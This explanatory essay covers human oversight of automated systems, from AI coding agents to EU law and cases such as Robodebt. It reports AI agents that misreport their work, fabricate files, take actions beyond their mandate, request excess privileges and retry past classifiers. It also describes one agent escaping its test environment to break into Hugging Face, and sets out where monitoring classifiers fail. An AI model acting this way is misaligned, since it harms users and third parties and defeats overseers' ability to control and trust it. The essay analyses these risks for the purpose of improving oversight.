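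Rehearsing a restart matters because a system behaves differently when it is starting up than when it is running. Facebook had practised for the loss of a data centre or a region, but never for the loss of its whole internal network. It says those exercises helped it restore services gradually and so avoid a surge in demand that could have overloaded its electrical equipment. Amazon had not rehearsed recovering its server leases, and has said it will add tests of that recovery. A full rehearsal on a national grid would mean cutting off the public's power, so grid operators practise in simulators and test individual power stations. The station tests can show that a hydroelectric plant starts without outside power, but not that dozens of crews can reconnect a whole country's network in the right order.

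## Supervising AI agents

Rehearsing a failure helps most when the system will behave in much the same way next time, and an AI agent is less certain to do so. If a programmer tells an agent to fix a fault on a website, the agent might read forty files, edit three, run some tests, install a missing program and try again. Nobody specified those steps beforehand, and the agent may take different ones if it attempts the same task again.

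The model inside an agent learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no fixed list of its modes. Rushby could search an autopilot's design for surprises because he could write down its states and the events that changed them, which an agent's designers cannot do. No display can show the user which mode the agent is in, either.

Trials also reveal less when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If it takes a harmful step in one run out of 200, 20 trial runs have about a 90 per cent chance of including no harmful step (0.995²⁰).

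An agent's fluent description of its work may not match what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. They also describe agents calling nonexistent tools or misreporting what a tool returned. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary could miss all of these problems.

An agent can also do harm while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents involving Claude Code, its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone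 else.

### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose a hypothetical agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. One reviewer could check 180 actions an hour, or 30 per cent of them. To check all 600, the reviewer could spend only 6 seconds on each. Even 20 seconds may be too short, because a command that looks harmless can be dangerous in combination with an earlier one.

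Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. A person who has 6 seconds to check each action is in that position. Companies have therefore tried several ways to reduce how much the person has to check.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Where it breaks |
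|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One proposed command at a time | After many harmless requests, people stop reading them |
| Approve a plan | A summary of the steps the agent intends to take | The agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may omit the dangerous detail |
| Watch and interrupt | A stream of actions and comments as the agent works | The stream moves too fast, and some actions finish before anyone can stop them |
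| Automatic checks that escalate to a person | Only what the checking program refers to them | The person never sees the dangerous actions that the check allows |
| Limited permissions and reversible actions | Requests for more access, and the finished work | People grant too much access, and some actions cannot be undone |

Most products combine several of these.

### Approving each action

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving permission requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 per cent.

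A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an approval rate does not measure. Planting a dangerous request and seeing whether people refuse it provides better evidence.

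Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. The experimenters gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action.

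Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases where only one of the two blocked the command. The other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, people caught only 6, or about 5 per cent. Adding this kind of human approval would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

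Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner.

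Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. An engineer who risked deleting a live database would probably be more careful. But even if the real detection rate were three times 13.6 per cent, most dangerous commands would still go undetected.

Many users have reduced the number of permission requests they see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Like the Therac-25 operators who kept pressing P, these users have mostly found that approving requests does no harm.

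### Plans and interruptions

Users seem to take more care over plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is short, arrives before the work starts and concerns something the user has an opinion on. But a programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, so this figure does not show that people catch dangerous plans.

An agent can also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers tended to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent does not follow the plan or the tests do not cover the fault.

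As users gain experience with an agent, they tend to shift from approving its actions to monitoring it. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

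Experienced users may have learned where trouble usually starts and so supervise more efficiently, or they may have become complacent about everything except the faults they have seen before. The figures fit both explanations because they do not include the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

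Interrupting an agent is less useful if it has already started actions that will continue without it. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, a person who then stopped the agent might also have had to find the queue and cancel the deletions.

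### Checks that call a person

Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most human approvals with a series of checks. The agent can read files and edit the project without review. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then examines any action it flagged more carefully. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The system alerts a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

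Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision and second examination | 0.4% | 17% |

If an agent took 600 actions an hour, the first version would wrongly block about 51 of them and the complete system about 2.4. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), only about 2 per cent of the complete system's blocks would be correct. However, the agent responds to most false alarms by trying another method, so they seldom interrupt the user.

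But an agent that tries again also has another chance to get a dangerous action past the check. Suppose it tries up to three different ways of reaching the same harmful result, and the classifier independently has a 17 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through before a third block brings in a person is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. Most agents will probably not persist like this, but the rule is meant to catch those that do.

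The 17 per cent figure is also uncertain because it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up some proposed changes without intending to let it overwrite the shared history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a fluent explanation cannot lead it to approve a command. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

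Results from ordinary use also favour the automatic mode. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatic ones. This evidence is less clear because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

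In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in automatic mode succeeded. This is little evidence of how well the checks work, because attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without them.

Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. It acknowledges that the automatic mode could be worse for someone who actually checks every action carefully.

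### Limits that work without attention

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent harm even when nobody is watching. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it cannot delete the records, even if it misunderstands its task. It also helps if actions are reversible. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code so they can undo a bad edit, but nobody can recall a confidential file after an agent has published it.

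The average harm per year is

n × (1 − c) × L

where n is the number of dangerous actions that an agent attempts, c is the proportion that the checks catch, and L is the average loss from each action that gets through. Suppose an agent attempts ten such actions a year, and each would cost 100,000 dollars. If people catch 13.6 per cent, the company loses 864,000 dollars on average. If a classifier catches 89 per cent, it loses 110,000. If nobody checks anything but backups and narrow permissions reduce each loss to 10,000 dollars, it loses 100,000. The classifier and the limits together would bring the average down to 11,000. (The detection rates are from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are invented.)

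People often grant agents too much access because narrow permissions are inconvenient. Someone has to configure each new ability, and many tasks need network access, which opens a way out of an isolated environment. Agents can also ask for more access than they need. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and a classifier blocked it.

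### Amazon's outages

Excessive permissions were central to a disruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating the system. Kiro reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and no second person had to review its changes.

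Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, because someone had set up an access role incorrectly, and says any developer tool could have caused it. It also says the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one region, and that no customers asked about it. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about what to call the cause, but both accounts involve excessive access. The same role would have been less dangerous if held by a person who would hesitate before deleting a working system.

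The larger outages came in March 2026, on Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the site had four incidents of the highest severity in a week. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives details of two:

| Date | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times, about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Partly Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q |
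| 5 March | 6.3 million lost orders | A change to the live system that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

An internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss the incidents, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

Amazon says none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its systems for letting an engineering team's mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

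The public evidence supports a smaller role for AI than many headlines suggested. The outage on 5 March caused about 50 times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March, and it was reportedly caused by a skipped approval process, not an AI tool. The internal document could still have been right about a longer pattern, because AI tools let engineers make more changes, which gives reviewers more to check. Outsiders cannot test this without knowing how many changes were made and how many failed.

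Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Fortune (2026) repeat the report that senior engineers must approve less senior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV describes a broader 90-day programme in which engineers needed two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

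If Amazon did introduce the senior sign-off, it could help in a case like the one with the wiki, since an experienced engineer may know that a page is out of date. But the reviewer might see only the finished change and not the advice behind it. Reviews could also take too much time. If a senior engineer supports eight colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day. The engineer would have to hurry them, delay them or approve some changes unread. A rule limited to the most critical systems is therefore more realistic than one that covers every change.

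### A week without noticing

People noticed the outages at Amazon quickly because customers could not buy things, but an agent can also do harm that its supervisors do not see. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of this timeline comes from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies partly on unnamed sources.

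| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 | The agent tries to leave its test environment |
| 11 to 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face takes place |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose |
| 18 to 19 | OpenAI's staff find signs of the escape in their own logs |
| About 20 | The two companies first discuss the incident |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

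By this account, OpenAI discovered what its agent had done about nine days after the first attempt and five days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's monitoring system used language models to sort through security data and flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. The company then removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and began to replace stolen credentials.

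OpenAI had the records it needed but did not read them in time. Sources told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a reason to press it. The supervisors, like those at FirstEnergy in 2003, needed an alert when the automation left its normal limits.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

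Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They argue that developers cannot test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. That person is usually the user, who wants to finish a task and receives requests for approval along the way. The user tires, stops following the details and gradually loses the skills needed to judge the work.

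They add that users' fatigue can also affect the agent, because developers may train it on users' approvals, and a tired user approves whatever is easy to skim. Training could then reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful supervision even harder. An agent might also learn which faults people are unlikely to check for.

The evidence for these claims comes from different kinds of technology:

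| Claim | Evidence about AI agents | Evidence about other technology |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading requests | Planted commands, approval rates, users' own reports | Complacency in simulators, ignored alarms |
| People lose track of the work | Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of developers | Decades of research on operators and pilots |
| Long use weakens skill and judgement | Mostly users' own reports | Disputed results from colonoscopy, short experiments with AI assistants |
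| Poor approvals make agents harder to supervise | No direct demonstration | Chatbots that flatter users, who then prefer them |

The first claim has good support, and the second is plausible because agents create the conditions that caused trouble in older systems. The third is much less certain. The available experiments mostly compare people who used AI with people who did the work themselves, so any loss of skill among the AI users may have occurred because they stopped practising rather than because they supervised a machine.

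A fair test would need three groups: people who do the work by hand, people who supervise an agent closely, and people who accept its results without checking. If the close supervisors later did worse than the first group but better than the third, supervision would have preserved some skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such experiment, so their evidence does not fully support their slogan. The feedback loop is a reasonable hypothesis, and developers could test it by comparing users' approvals with later, independent checks of the same work.

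Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is real, but experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that some adaptation occurs. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but say that no display will cure the fatigue of a long session. A further objection is that well-behaved agents will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents.

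The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and assigning approval to someone who does not benefit from it. They also propose measuring supervision. Reviewers may have stopped reading if their reviews become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit them.

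Planted errors, like those that airports use to test baggage screeners, are probably the most useful of these ideas. A coding tool can display a false command and then withdraw it without running anything, as in Anthropic's experiment. Most of the other remedies come from research on other kinds of systems, and few have been properly tested with AI agents.

### The case for optimism

In some respects, agents are easier to supervise than aircraft or power grids. Software can record every command an agent gives, and people can search that record and compare it with the agent's own account of what it did. An agent working on a private copy of some code can also stop for an hour without harm, which gives a person time to understand the problem. An agent that trades shares or runs a live website may not be able to stop safely.

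AI can also do much of the reading. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events. At 20 seconds each, one person would have needed about 94 hours to read them. The company used language models to build a timeline and identify the stolen credentials. Some commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran a model on its own computers instead. Other companies would benefit from setting up such a model before an incident.

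The strongest evidence for AI checks is that the classifier caught more than six times as many planted commands as people did. But it may make similar errors to the agent it checks, especially if both come from the same company and were trained on similar data. A supervisor could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and adding simple rules that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a ban on deleting backups.

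People can then spend their time on decisions that come up a few times a day, such as what an agent may access, whether its plan makes sense and whether to release its work. Twenty such decisions a day, at 10 minutes each, would take a supervisor 3.3 hours, as long as it would take to read one hour of the agent's actions.

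## Human oversight in law, and who is held responsible

Companies mostly decide for themselves how closely people supervise an AI agent, but lawmakers in many countries have begun to require human oversight of systems that can seriously affect people's lives. The European Union's AI Act calls such systems "high-risk", a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration.

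### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, who develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after other safeguards. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

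*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the full article, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The examples below concern an imaginary system that scores job applicants.

| Ability | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the system misjudges career breaks | Some limits are still unknown |
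| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter reads the application as well as the score | People who know about the bias still show it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 70 is not a 70 per cent chance of success | A clear explanation can make a wrong score more convincing |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter interviews someone whom the system rejected | People also override correct outputs |
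| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter suspends the scoring | Rejection letters may already have gone out |

The provider must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act therefore requires suitable conditions for oversight, but does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch. For example, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a recruiter who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong score.

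The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. The second check adds less protection than it seems to, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes.

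None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

### When human involvement counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

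Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that the word "solely", read literally, means the rule no longer applies once a person has any nominal part in the decision. An organisation could therefore avoid the rule by paying someone to approve the machine's decisions without reading them.

Regulators and judges have tried to close this loophole. European and British data protection authorities expect a reviewer to weigh the machine's recommendation against all other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender's staff formally decide.

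The authorities have also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often, but the rate of agreement is a poor test of this. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Like the approval rates for AI agents, that figure means little unless we know how many of the recommendations were right. A rule that rewarded disagreement would also encourage reviewers to reject correct recommendations.

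### A rule that tests the handover

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and control their speed on motorways while the driver does something else. European and Japanese authorities, among others, use it to approve new models. The car must monitor whether the driver is available and ask the driver to take over before it reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds and then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manufacturer must demonstrate these functions in tests before it can sell the car.

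The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. In the invented distribution of takeover times used earlier, which has a mean of 3 seconds, about 3 drivers in 1,000 would need more than 10 seconds to take over, and the automatic stop is there for those drivers.

These tests show that the car prompts the driver to take over, gives up control when the driver does, and copes if the driver doesn't respond, but not how well ordinary drivers would drive just after watching a film or using a phone. Still, a manufacturer can fail these tests, and it is harder to imagine one failing a duty to keep people aware of their biases.

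### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that an official have discretion over the final decision, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Meaningful oversight typically requires the official to be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much.

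He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

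Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

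He proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to publish a report before adopting an algorithm for important decisions. The report would explain why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that it is reliable and that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself. If the algorithm was untrustworthy and the decisions needed much discretion, people alone would make them. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the system was.

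Green's proposal depends only on the claim that nobody should assume oversight works, and the evidence for that is good. The evidence does not quite show that oversight is impossible. Much of it comes from experiments on single predictions, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A fair report should also count the errors that officials make without the algorithm, since those continue during a long approval process.

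### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of this criticism but would not give up on oversight. They propose that it is effective if and only if the overseer has:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the possible remedies;
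- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. If an employer gives someone a stop button that does nothing, or a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, that person is not fully responsible for missing a failure.

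The first three conditions correspond fairly well to Article 14. The ability to override and stop a system gives the overseer causal power, while understanding the system and interpreting its output provide epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no equivalent in the Act, which regulates actions and not motives. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act mentions automation bias but not exhaustion, motivation or other biases.

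The four conditions help an organisation predict where oversight will fail, but they are not the evidence that Green wants. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on context. Two experts could therefore agree on the conditions and still disagree about whether a particular recruiter meets them.

EDPS builds on these conditions and assigns most of the work to organisations. Its guidance, which it does not present as legal interpretation, recommends giving overseers enough time, training them on real failures, protecting them when they override the system, and having outsiders audit the whole arrangement. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions.

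The guidance also describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. Those who did were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and the professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Power and knowledge would not have been enough to make them effective overseers, because their employers' goals conflicted with the purpose of the oversight.

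### The conditions applied to Robodebt

From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records and often spread a year's income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, or an average of 1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. The system would then treat the person as having hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

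| Condition | What the staff had |
|---|---|
| Causal power | In theory, they could override a debt notice |
| Epistemic access | The tax record gave a yearly total, so they needed payslips to know when the person had earned the money |
| Self-control | Targets for the number of notices discouraged careful review |
| Fitting intentions | Managers rewarded volume over accuracy |

EDPS treats Robodebt mainly as a failure of intentions, and says the staff had the power and understanding to override the system. It seems to overestimate what the staff could know. A conscientious employee who looked only at the tax record could not have told a real debt from a false one. The employee could have refused to issue a notice without payslips, but that would have meant rejecting the method, which was a decision for senior officials. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone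 could not justify such a debt.

Overseers can also have causal power formally but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who examined only the software would have found that the override worked and missed the managers' restrictions.

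### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a technological system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green's account of a wrongful arrest in Detroit fits this description. Police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but the chief and his department were responsible for giving them such a tool.

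Only the supervisor at the wheel faced criminal punishment after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, although the Safety Board had also criticised the company's safety management. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

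She was partly at fault, however, because she was looking at her phone instead of the road. Uber had also left her alone in a job that people do badly. Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to be responsible for the same harm, so her fault does not reduce Uber's. The idea of a crumple zone describes how the criminal law distributed the blame better than it describes her conduct.

In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In a civil case over the crash, Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

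In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the 129 million dollars in compensation was about 43 million, and the jury added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The two cases do not show a trend, because a civil jury can divide fault into percentages, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed an offence. The Tesla verdict shows that a distracted driver is not always held solely responsible. It also gives manufacturers a financial reason to consider what drivers will actually do.

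EDPS would have investigators first ask why a system produced too many alerts or gave an operator too little time, and then ask why the operator missed something. Gaube and colleagues suggest documenting each person's authority and duties in advance. When they tried this with a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is much easier to correct before someone is harmed and the overseers have a reason to deny responsibility.

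### How to test oversight

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether the overseer is trained and whether a stop button exists. This requires few resources, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers catch no errors. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record which errors they detect and correct.

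Suppose researchers give a reviewer 1,000 automated decisions, including 100 in which they have planted an error. (The figures are invented.)

| | Machine wrong | Machine right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 60 | 90 |
| Reviewer accepts | 40 | 810 |

The machine alone would have made 100 mistakes. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of them but also wrongly overrides 90 correct decisions, so 130 mistakes remain: the 40 missed errors and the 90 wrong overrides. The reviewer makes the decisions worse, and a test that measured only detection would not show this.

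This reviewer overrides 10 per cent of correct decisions. By the earlier comparison of right and wrong overrides, the review would reduce mistakes only if the machine were wrong more than 14 per cent of the time. If the reviewer overrode only 1 per cent of correct decisions, that threshold would fall to 1.6 per cent. An override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so researchers should check the reviewer's replacement decisions too. They should also give more weight to the mistakes that hurt people most.

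An evaluation of human oversight should compare the supervised system with people working without the machine and with the machine working alone. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report that a working group of specialists proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how long people take to resolve a problem. The slowest responses matter as much as the average, since a correct override is useless if it comes after a payment has stopped or a car has crashed.

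A short test with many planted errors will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. Planting one error in 200 decisions is more realistic, but reviewers would have to work through 20,000 decisions to see 100 errors. That would take ten reviewers 20 working days if each checked 100 decisions a day. Researchers also have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change substantially.

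That is expensive, especially for a small company. But Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. In 2025 they listed two relevant standards still in development: a trustworthiness framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105. According to Sterz and colleagues, even a finished European standard would only create a presumption of compliance, and a court could still find the oversight ineffective. In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues still described compliance as hard to test.

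Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For a system that can cut off someone's income, it would be safer to require the experiment from the start. A checklist is enough to establish that a stop button exists and that somebody has the authority to press it.
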